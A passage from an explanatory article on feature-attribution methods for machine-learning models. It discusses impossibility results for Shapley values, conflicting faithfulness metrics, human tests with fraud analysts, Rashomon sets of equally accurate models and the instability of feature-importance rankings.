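The theorem assumes a rich enough class of models. For any two local descriptions, the class must include models that fit them near the input and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

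### How much the theorem covers

"No better than random guessing" means that, in the worst case, a user who knows only the scores and that the model belongs to a rich class has no guarantee of doing better than chance. It does not imply that Shapley values will give the wrong direction half the time on the models people actually train, or that the scores are false. In the lending example, +10 points correctly describes the difference between the applicant and the baseline.

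Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they calculated that under certain baselines the score has the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They determined the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network.

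Shapley values and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The poor image results may be partly due to the choice of features, because the questions were about single pixels, which rarely matter alone.

People do use scores to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. That conclusion may be correct, but a score near zero cannot establish it.

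The theorem applies to explainers that are both complete and linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove in an appendix that Shapley values have both properties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misdescribes the theorem as proving that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", which would mean it applied to no explainer. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) does show a conflict of this kind, but only after adding two more conditions, including a strong form of symmetry.

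*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises the theorem as the claim that linear models cannot capture models with many linear pieces. Each of the two lending models needs only two pieces between £20,000 and £32,000.

The theorem does not apply to an explainer that lacks one of the properties, but lacking one does not make an explainer reliable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), for example, introduces a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear, because only the differences between its scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The theorem therefore does not apply to this method, but only a separate test could show whether its scores predict what the model does.

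Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the negative results to other explainers. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some possible behavior of the model on a random sample of other inputs that the prediction alone does not rule out. The November 2026 version proves that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that Shapley values are uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. Both results hold for any finite number of explanations.

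This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that the gradient perfectly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. How small the changes must be depends on how quickly the slope can change, and the user cannot learn that from the gradient. The gradient becomes informative if the user knows a limit on how quickly the slope changes. Shapley values likewise become informative for trees of limited depth.

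Günther and colleagues therefore recommend giving users information about the model's complexity with the explanation. They judge explanations strictly, by what a user can rule out with certainty, but accept that an uninformative explanation can still be a useful heuristic for debugging. LIME's list of words for the newsgroup classifier was useful in this way.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs chosen to find out. If an applicant asks whether earning £4,000 more would change the decision, the user can find out by running the model once with the higher income, without an explanation method.

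Broader questions take more queries. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a medical classifier, meaning that changing those pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the auditor knows that the output never changes faster than the pixels do, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries would detect such an effect around 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

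Random queries give too low an estimate if the effect appears only near the edge of the range, where fewer of them land. A regular grid with three well-placed values per pixel would detect any such effect with certainty, but ten pixels would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries. The number triples with each added pixel, so this approach suits narrow questions that involve few pixels.

It also depends on knowing a limit on how fast the output can change. A random forest's output jumps from one value to another, so it has no such limit, and a finite set of queries could always miss a small region where the forest behaves differently. Jane could still give any applicant at the bank a definite answer about a specific change.

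### Regions where explanations agree

*GRANITE* takes a different approach and looks for parts of the data where the choice of explainer matters less. It traces disagreement between feature scores to two sources: features that act in combination, and features that depend on each other. The paper illustrates both with the model

*f* = 3*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ + 2*x*₄

where *x*₁ averages zero, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are each 1 or −1, and *x*₄ tends to be higher when *x*₃ is 1.

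The effect of *x*₁ depends on *x*₂. An explainer that averages over everything else gives *x*₁ a score of 0, because the cases with *x*₂ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1 cancel out. One that measures the effect of removing only *x*₁ gives it 3*x*₁*x*₂, and interventional Shapley values give it half of that. If the analyst separates the cases by the value of *x*₂, all three explainers give *x*₁ the same score, 3*x*₁ when *x*₂ = 1 and −3*x*₁ when *x*₂ = −1.

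The interventional and conditional approaches disagree about *x*₄ because it is statistically dependent on *x*₃. The interventional approach gives *x*₄ an attribution of 2*x*₄, while the conditional approach adds an amount for the information *x*₄ provides about *x*₃. Separating the cases by *x*₃ removes this difference.

*GRANITE* finds such groups by growing a small decision tree. At each step it tries possible splits and keeps the one that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen explanations. Its main example is a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals. One of the splits separates working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. For a model made of gradient-boosted trees, the share of the original disagreement that remained on test data was:

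| Source of disagreement | Type of explanation | Tree depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined effects | Single predictions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Combined effects | Whole model | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Dependent features | Single predictions | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Dependent features | Whole model | 26% | 6% | 3% |

A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions, few enough for a person to read. Results for a neural network and a random forest were similar. The method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. If effects change gradually, it may need many regions, which makes the explanation harder to follow.

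The agreement has a drawback, because the scores within a region compare each case only with others in that region. In the region where *x*₂ is always 1, *x*₂ gets a score of zero, even though it determines whether *x*₁ raises or lowers the output. A reader has to look at the splits as well as the scores to see that *x*₂ matters.

Even without either source of disagreement, the scores are not enough to answer every question. Lending models A and B use only salary, so there is no other feature for it to combine with or depend on. All the explainers that *GRANITE* compares would agree on +10 points for salary, but the applicant still would not know whether a pay rise would help.

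## Whether faithfulness metrics can settle the choice

Many researchers have tried to choose between explainers by scoring their explanations, much as analysts choose between models by scoring their predictions. A faithfulness metric scores how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. An analyst could run several explainers and keep whichever scored best if everyone accepted one metric, but Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying VXAI* that there is no consensus on which to use. They found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, some of which measure qualities other than faithfulness, such as brevity.

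### Three metrics and a reversal

Most faithfulness metrics alter the input and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its own prediction for the input *x*. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three well-known metrics:

- **Infidelity** = E[ ( φ·δ − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − δ)] )² ]. Here φ is the list of feature scores and δ is a random change to the input. The scores predict that the output will fall by φ·δ, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower is better.
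- **Sufficiency** = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*), where *R* is the set of features that the explanation names. Lower is better, because the named features should be enough to support the prediction.
- **Comprehensiveness** = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*). Higher is better, because the prediction should suffer when the named features are gone.

Suppose a model with three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, outputs 1 when all three are present, 0.9 with only *b* and *c*, 0.5 with only *a* and *c*, 0.5 with only *a*, and 0.2 with only *b*. One explanation names *a* as the important feature and another names *b*.

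| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| *b* | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The explanation that names *a* scores better on sufficiency because *a* alone supports more of the prediction than *b*, which does little by itself. The explanation that names *b* scores better on comprehensiveness because removing *b* halves the output, while removing *a* changes it little, since *b* and *c* together can almost replace *a*.

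Infidelity can disagree with both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features and an output of 20, and scored three explanations of the same prediction. They computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness using each explanation's two highest-scoring features.

| Feature scores | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
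| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric, and the one with zero infidelity scores worst on the other two. Like occlusion, it scores each feature by how much the output falls when that feature alone is removed. Its infidelity is zero because the changes δ in this example also remove one feature at a time. The same scores imply that removing the last two features together would lower the output by 3, but it actually falls by 19.

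### Unspecified claims and poor measurements

Shanklin and colleagues argue that metrics like these disagree because "faithful" does not say what an explanation claims. They break an evaluation down into three parts:

- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs on which to run the model.
- **An assessment rule:** what counts as a favourable response from the model at each of them.
- **An aggregation rule:** how to combine the results into one number, usually by averaging.

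They rewrite eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. All eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs. But "*a* is important" could mean that the prediction depends on *a* or that *a* is enough to support it, and the model's outputs can confirm one reading and refute the other. On this view, choosing the right metric requires first deciding what the explanation is for. Even that may not be enough. When Shanklin and colleagues apply the framework to notices for people refused loans, the setting justifies some choices and leaves others open.

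Other researchers think some metrics are poor measurements. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for image explanations and found that the metrics can be statistically unreliable, so rankings based on them can be untrustworthy. Fresz, Lörcher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, adapt two of these tests. The first checks whether a metric ranks the explainers consistently across images. The second checks whether different explainers score well on the same images. A metric that fails such tests is unlikely to be measuring what it should, although passing them does not show that it is.

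A metric that hides features can also err in the same way as an explainer that hides them. The model's output may fall because the altered input is unusual rather than because the hidden features mattered.

Better measurement could not resolve the conflict between metrics in the three-feature example, because every output there is already known exactly. Shanklin and colleagues' account explains that kind of conflict well, but it does not help when a single metric ranks the explainers differently for every image. That variation may be noise, or different explainers may suit different images, as Schlegel and Hänsch's flood maps suggest.

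Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement value chosen for a removed feature could be part of the claim in one setting and a source of measurement error in another. An analyst therefore can't always tell whether two conflicting scores measure different things or one of them is wrong.

### Changing a metric's settings

The value used to replace removed features can determine which explainer scores best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three explainers on images of handwritten digits. Their metric removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the model's output, and a lower score is better. They calculated it twice, once replacing the removed pixels with random noise and once blurring them.

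| Explainer | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (passes the output back through the network's layers) | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Saliency map | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP went from last place to first. Both replacements are common in published work, so a researcher could report either without attracting attention.

Metrics of this kind have at least three settings, and often more. The user also has to decide how many pixels to remove at a time, how to put different explainers' scores on the same scale, and whether to summarise the results by the area under a curve or by a correlation. Some choices depend on the data. For example, replacing pixels with black may change nothing in an image whose background is already black.

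Wickstrøm and colleagues describe how someone could search the accepted settings for the one that gives a favoured explainer the biggest lead. They propose ranking explainers across many settings. This makes the result harder to manipulate through a single setting, but someone still has to decide which settings to include.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared different metrics on five tabular datasets. They used Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, each with four baselines, and added random scores as a control. They scored all of these with three metrics:

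- **Prediction gap (PGI)** adds random noise to the top *k* features and measures how much the output changes.
- **Ablation** disturbs the features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's performance falls.
- **Bottleneck distance** compares the overall shape of each set of explanations with the shapes of the other sets, and favours the set most like the rest.

The first test had a known answer. It shuffled a growing share of correct explanations of a logistic regression between cases, so that each set was less faithful than the last. Only ablation tracked the decline throughout. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half of the explanations were matched with the wrong cases, and PGI did not change steadily.

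Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus among the metrics, but on all five datasets, PGI and ablation ranked the same three combinations of explainer and baseline as the best, in the same order. Bottleneck distance gave different results. It uses the model's predictions to map out each set of explanations, but it doesn't measure how the output responds to a changed input. As Barr and colleagues acknowledge, it measures only similarity, so if most of the candidates are bad, it will probably select a bad one.

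PGI was still sensitive to its settings. Barr and colleagues used it to compare baselines for integrated gradients on a spam dataset with 57 features. The best baseline was cases from the opposite class for *k* up to 11, a sample of the training data for *k* from 12 to 41, and the median for larger *k*. They found no theoretical reason to prefer one *k* to another. At the value they had fixed, random scores beat the median baseline.

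*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a comparison of explainers and metrics, finds that metrics that work in similar ways tend to give similar rankings. It warns that anyone who uses only a few metrics may pick several of the same kind and mistake their agreement for confirmation. PGI and ablation may agree partly because both disturb the top features.

Faithfulness metrics also conflict on the explanations that language models write. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two metrics gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations for a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four models. This is close to the 50% expected if each result were decided by a coin toss.

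### Models whose contributions are known

If researchers build the model themselves, they can compare an explanation with the truth. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that are sums of separate parts, such as

*F*(*x*) = *x*₁ + exp(*x*₄) + log(*x*₁*x*₄)

The true contribution of each part is its value for the input. An explainer that scores features one at a time has no score for a part that combines two features, as the logarithm does here. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group the features that are connected by overlapping parts, add up the explainer's scores for the group, and compare that total with the total of the parts' values.

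They generated 2,000 such models and also trained additive models and neural networks on real data. The error in the table is the cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the true ones. This distance is 0 if the two are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated.

| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
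| COMPAS, neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | not available |
| Home-equity credit, additive model | 0.949 | 0.003 | not available |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP did best throughout. On the artificial models, every explainer's errors grew as the models used more features and as each part of a model combined more features.

The test suits SHAP, though. When a model is a sum of separate parts, exact interventional Shapley values give each connected group of features its true contribution minus that contribution's average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. Exact values would therefore score perfectly, and SHAP's remaining errors presumably come from estimating them. SHAPR has a different target, because it is designed for features that depend on each other and it can share credit between them. The results show how accurately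 each program recovers contributions in this sense, but an analyst who wants a different kind of contribution can't use them to choose.

Adding up scores within a group also hides how an explainer divides the credit among the group's features. The lending model approves anyone with a high salary or a guarantor. For an applicant with both, an explainer would pass the test whether it split the credit equally between the two features or gave all of it to either one.

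Carmichael and Scheirer also compared faithfulness with fidelity, which is how accurately the sum of a feature-scoring explainer's contributions predicts the model's output. For one model, the two measures ranked the explainers in the same order, but for the additive model of home-equity credit, the rank correlation was only 0.2.

### Scoring explanations on real cases only

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a metric called AXE that needs neither known contributions nor altered inputs. It tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

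1. Take the *n* features with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the *k* real cases most similar to this one on those features alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for those cases to predict its output for this one.
4. Repeat for every case and report how often the prediction is right.

Using four features and five neighbours, AXE scored four conflicting explanations of one diabetes prediction: 0.4 for plain gradients, 0.6 for LIME, 0.8 for integrated gradients and 1.0 for SHAP. A difference of 0.2 corresponds to a single neighbouring patient, so the ranking for this one prediction is fragile.

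The main experiment used models built to fool LIME and SHAP. These models base their predictions on race or sex for real cases, but on an innocuous feature for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explainer reports the innocuous feature. Rawal and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and dataset, and AXE gave the accurate explanation a better score than the misleading ones in all ten. PGI failed to do so in three, and a companion metric that disturbs the lowest-ranked features failed in seven. Both metrics can be fooled because they also run the model on artificial inputs.

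*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, presents the same results as a way to tell apart models that predict about equally well. It also points out a weakness in scoring explanations by whether the rank or sign of each feature matches a known answer. A linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has the same feature order and signs as one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, so an explanation gets the same score for both.

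AXE also misses some errors. It ignores signs, so reversing every sign in an explanation doesn't change the score. It measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, and a feature can do that even if the model doesn't use it. If the applicants with a missed payment are exactly the ones with a low credit rating, AXE gives the same score to an explanation that names either feature, even if the model has access to only one. The tests on deceptive models did not cover this case, because those models' innocuous features predicted the output poorly.

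Rawal and colleagues defend the restriction to real cases on the principle that a model's behaviour on inputs it will never receive should not affect the explanation. That is reasonable for a bank that wants to summarise its past decisions. But an auditor who asks what would have happened to the same applicant with a different race may need the inputs that AXE excludes.

### Testing explanations on fraud analysts

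Another option is to test whether explanations help people do their jobs, instead of measuring faithfulness. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model, a variant of a random forest, had made uncertain predictions for all of these payments. Half were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

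| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and model's score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate without the model's help. Seeing its score made them faster, but their accuracy fell to little better than chance, perhaps because the score is least informative for borderline payments. Adding an explanation seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

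The experiment also did not identify a best explainer. Analysts' accuracy differed by only about three percentage points across the three explainers, and Jesus and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect differences of 15 points. Analysts decided fastest with TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models, and tended to rate it the most useful, although their accuracy was lowest with it. They worked through the stages in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the differences between stages.

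Dembinsky and colleagues call tests with people the gold standard for judging whether explanations help, but keep them separate from tests of faithfulness. An explanation that always told analysts to check the billing address might help them catch fraud even if the model ignored billing addresses. A faithful explanation could make a wrong score more convincing. The first explanation would be better for a retailer that only wants to stop fraud, but useless to an engineer trying to repair the model.

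### From a metric back to an explainer

Rawal and colleagues make a more general objection to metrics that compare an explanation's predictions with the model's outputs on altered inputs. For any such metric, one can search for the feature scores that minimise its error on each input. This search is itself an explainer, and by definition no other explainer can beat it on that metric. As one would expect from *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, the best explainer can be a version of LIME, the gradient or SHAP, depending on how the metric alters the inputs. An analyst's choice among these metrics therefore largely determines whether LIME or SHAP scores better.

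Choosing a metric therefore raises the same problem as choosing an explanation method, but it can be easier to handle. Few people at a bank could say whether a kernel width should be 0.5 or 2, but many could say whether they want to know which single change would most affect a decision or which facts were enough to support it. Once they have decided this and chosen what replaces a removed feature, the analyst can often calculate the answer by running the model, without comparing explainers. If they want to know only "how the model works", several metrics will remain reasonable and may favour different explanations.

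Metrics can still rule out bad explanations without settling which of the others is best. If an explanation names only a feature that the model ignores, removing that feature doesn't change the prediction, and keeping only that feature leaves the model with nothing to base its prediction on, so the explanation fails on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

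## How the choice of model and the choice of explainer combine

Faithfulness metrics compare explanations of a model that someone has already selected. Often other models predict about as well, and the same explainer can produce different explanations for each. An organisation that has not yet committed to a model can therefore choose from many more explanations than it has explainers.

### Many models with nearly the same error

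Many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. Suppose an analyst wants to predict an outcome with a linear equation that uses only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman's three example equations use 14 different variables, and only one variable appears in more than one equation.

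Other kinds of model can also differ while having about the same error. Breiman could remove a random 2–3% of the training cases and get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights, on data with only three features, produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Rudin (2025) restates in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that statisticians therefore cannot determine which model generated the data.

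To make "nearly the same error" precise, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from a class of models *F*, a reference model *f*₀ and a tolerance ε. If *L* is the expected loss, the Rashomon set is

*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + ε }

The analyst chooses both ε and *F*, so the set depends on how much accuracy they think is worth giving up and which kinds of model they consider.

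A small example shows how much the models in such a set can differ. Suppose a lender has credit scores from two agencies, A and B, and the two scores are identical for every past applicant. The outcome is the score plus random noise, and both the score and the noise have a variance of 1. A model that gives weight *w* to A and 1 − *w* to B then makes the same predictions for past applicants whatever *w* is, so the data cannot favour any value. Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a feature with a form of permutation importance, expressed as a ratio:

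reliance = loss with the feature scrambled / loss without scrambling

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. With squared error as the loss, reliance on A is 1 + 2*w*² and reliance on B is 1 + 2(1 − *w*)².

| Weight on A | Reliance on A | Reliance on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 2.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 2.28 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Exploring the cloud of variable importance*, found a trade-off of this kind in data on rearrests. Among models that predicted almost equally well, criminal history was less important in those where race was more important. An analyst who saw only one of these models could conclude that race hardly matters or that it matters a great deal, depending on the model. Dong and Rudin therefore record every feature's importance in every good model, which they call a variable importance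 cloud. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, built a version of the cloud from Shapley values.

### Two hundred candidate explanations

Explanations can therefore differ because the explainer changes or because the model changes. Rawal and colleagues used different methods to explain the same diabetes prediction from one neural network, and plain gradients ranked a measure of family history first while SHAP ranked glucose first. In the example of the two agencies, only the model changes, and the measure of importance stays the same.

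If two analysts use different models and different explainers and their reports conflict, comparing the reports will not show which difference caused the conflict. They would have to run both explainers on both models and compare the four results.

The choices multiply, so ten acceptable models, five explainers and four settings for each explainer give 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 candidate explanations of the same decision. Some combinations may be impossible. For example, gradient methods do not work on random forests.

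Suppose a particular feature had a 10% chance of coming first in any one explanation, and an analyst tried 20 of the 200. If the tries were independent, the chance that the feature came first at least once would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Real tries are not independent, because the models have learnt from the same data and some explainers, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, are closely related. If the 20 tries were five groups of four near-copies, the chance that at least one ranks a given feature first would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An analyst who picked explainers that tend to differ could get a higher chance. The 10% chance per try is also artificial, because a feature that dominates every good model will come first almost every time, and a feature that none of them uses almost never will.

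The 88% is therefore only an illustration, but honest analysts face the same selection problem as people deliberately searching for a convenient answer. An analyst who tries a few combinations of model and explainer and keeps the most sensible-looking explanation has also chosen from a large pool.

### The same answer for different reasons

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* tests how much the model matters by comparing five types of model on 24 tabular datasets. Four are built from trees: a random forest and three versions of gradient boosting (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. The fifth is logistic regression. The study kept only the test cases that all five models labeled the same way, 68.3% on average. It then calculated SHAP values for each model and the rank correlation between the values for each pair of models,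 making 93,510 comparisons in total.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two versions of gradient boosting | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and gradient boosting | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Logistic regression and any tree-based model | 0.40 to 0.43 |

Overall, the correlation averaged 0.676 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.415 for pairs of a tree-based model and logistic regression. It was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of all comparisons.

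The differences extended to the top-ranked features, which people are most likely to read. For 200 people in a census dataset, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction about income, but their top three features differed for all but one person. XGBoost's top features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation. Logistic regression's were education, sex and age, so an auditor looking for reliance on sex would find it in only one of the two explanations.

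The study attributes the gap to combined effects. If salary matters only for applicants with large debts, trees can represent this directly, while a logistic regression without an interaction term has to spread the effect over salary and debts separately. The two models can still put most applicants on the same side of the threshold, but they may be much less alike in other respects, because different probabilities can produce the same label. Logistic regression was also less accurate on average, at 79.2% against 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree-based models, so a tolerance of one percentage point would often exclude it from the Rashomon set.

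Another difficulty is that the study changed the explainer along with the model, using TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, which can treat absent features differently. When it used LIME for all the models, on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair was only 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP. The study attributes this to LIME fitting a linear model to everything, which makes different models look more alike. Whether the gap shrank for that reason or because the explainer stayed the same, the effect of changing the model depends on which explainer the analyst uses.

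Factors other than the type of model also matter. In a separate comparison that included neural networks, the average correlation was 0.83 between linear models and 0.72 between tree-based models, but only 0.55 between two neural networks. That is barely above the 0.51 to 0.53 for models of different types. The study suggests that networks trained from different starting points reach different solutions, as Breiman's networks did.

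Retraining XGBoost on the same data with a new random seed gave a correlation of exactly 1. The study takes this as evidence that randomness in training contributes nothing to the gap. But XGBoost's default settings use every row and column for each tree, so a new seed probably reproduced the same model.

### Ranking correlated features

Caraker and colleagues did retrain XGBoost with random sampling of rows and columns, and the order of correlated features often changed. They also proved that no ranking of features by their overall importance can have all of the following properties when good models put two features in opposite orders:

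- **Faithful:** if one feature is more important than another in a given model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every good model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The proof compares the lending model that has a weight of 0.8 on agency A with the one that has a weight of 0.2. A is more important in the first model and B in the second. A complete ranking has to put either A or B higher. If it puts A higher, stability requires A to be higher for both models, but faithfulness to the second model requires B to be higher. If it puts B higher, stability conflicts with faithfulness to the first model in the same way.

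Caraker and colleagues show that good models will disagree about how to rank two features if the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping the features inside a model then produces an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Correlation alone does not guarantee this disagreement. If two features are correlated but one has ten times the effect of the other, every model within a small tolerance of the best may rank the stronger one first, and the theorem does not apply to that pair.

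The paper's 50% flip rate for rankings also concerns interchangeable features. Either feature is equally likely to rank higher, so two independently trained models disagree about the order with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Rankings of other correlated features can be more stable. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, while another two with a correlation of 0.99 had a flip rate of 28%.

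Changing the explainer can remove some of the conflict. Conditional Shapley values depend only on what a model does with realistic inputs, and every lending model gives the same output for any given past applicant, so A and B tie however a model weights them. If the agencies' scores differ slightly, though, the agency with more weight in the model gets the larger attribution. Caraker and colleagues likewise report that conditional SHAP does not remove the conflict when features have equal causal effects.

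They go on to predict how unequal the importance of two correlated features will be in gradient-boosted trees, which takes stronger assumptions. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. Another is that any feature in a correlated group can be the first one chosen, and that it then leaves the others only the part of the signal they do not share with it. For a correlation of ρ, this gives

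importance of the first feature / importance of another = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.26, but in simulations by Caraker and colleagues, the first feature had only 1.99 times as many splits when each tree had a single split, and 1.30 times as many when trees had three levels. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. The proof checker Lean has confirmed that the results follow from the assumptions, but it cannot check whether real software satisfies those assumptions. In a random forest the trees grow independently, so the ratio should approach 1 as the forest grows. Jane's forest at the bank would give the two agencies nearly equal importance, although which one ranked first would still be random.

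Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each. They called a dataset unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. By that standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The survey counted any correlated pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the most important feature. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could change order, which may partly explain why 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

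### Averaging over retrained models

If a ranking cannot have all three properties, an analyst can give up completeness and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues propose training perhaps 25 models with different seeds, calculating each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averaging the results across models. The lender keeps using its original model and changes only the explanation.

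In simulations with correlated features, the flip rate fell from 16–19% for single models to 3–4% for averages over 25 models. The averages for two interchangeable features approach each other as the number of models grows, but they will rarely be equal, and which one is higher is still a matter of chance. The analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues use a standard test, in which two features tie if the gap between their averages is less than 1.96 standard errors.

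For features that do differ in average importance, they estimate the number of models needed to keep the chance of the wrong order at 5%:

*M* ≥ 2.71 σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true gap in average importance, and σ is how much the gap varies from one model to the next. For the most unstable pair in the breast-cancer data, Δ was about 0.15σ, which requires about 120 models. Training that many is easy with small trees on a small dataset but could take a great deal of compute with a large neural network.

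In 2001, Breiman suggested a different kind of averaging, combining the predictions of many competing models. In one project on toxic chemicals, averaging logistic regressions that each used four of 15 variables gave more accurate and more stable results than a single four-variable regression. The combined model then makes the decisions, so an explanation of it describes the model in use. The average Caraker and colleagues propose describes what training tends to produce, which may not match the one model the lender uses.

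### Ranges, and the model actually used

Fisher and colleagues prefer to report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all the models in the Rashomon set. With weights between 0 and 1, the range for each credit agency is 1 to 3. The lower ends show that a good model can do without A or without B. Read separately, the ranges do not show that every good model needs at least one of the two. A variable importance cloud keeps that information.

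They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting rearrest, using the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County. Their models predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending from five features, and they set the tolerance at 10% of the loss.

| Features scrambled together | Reliance in the reference model | Range over good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
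| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Fisher and colleagues found that scrambling race and sex increased the loss of any good model by at most 56%, and that some good models relied on neither. They conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest role in the COMPAS score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on stand-ins for them that are missing from the data. Nobody outside the company can check that assumption.

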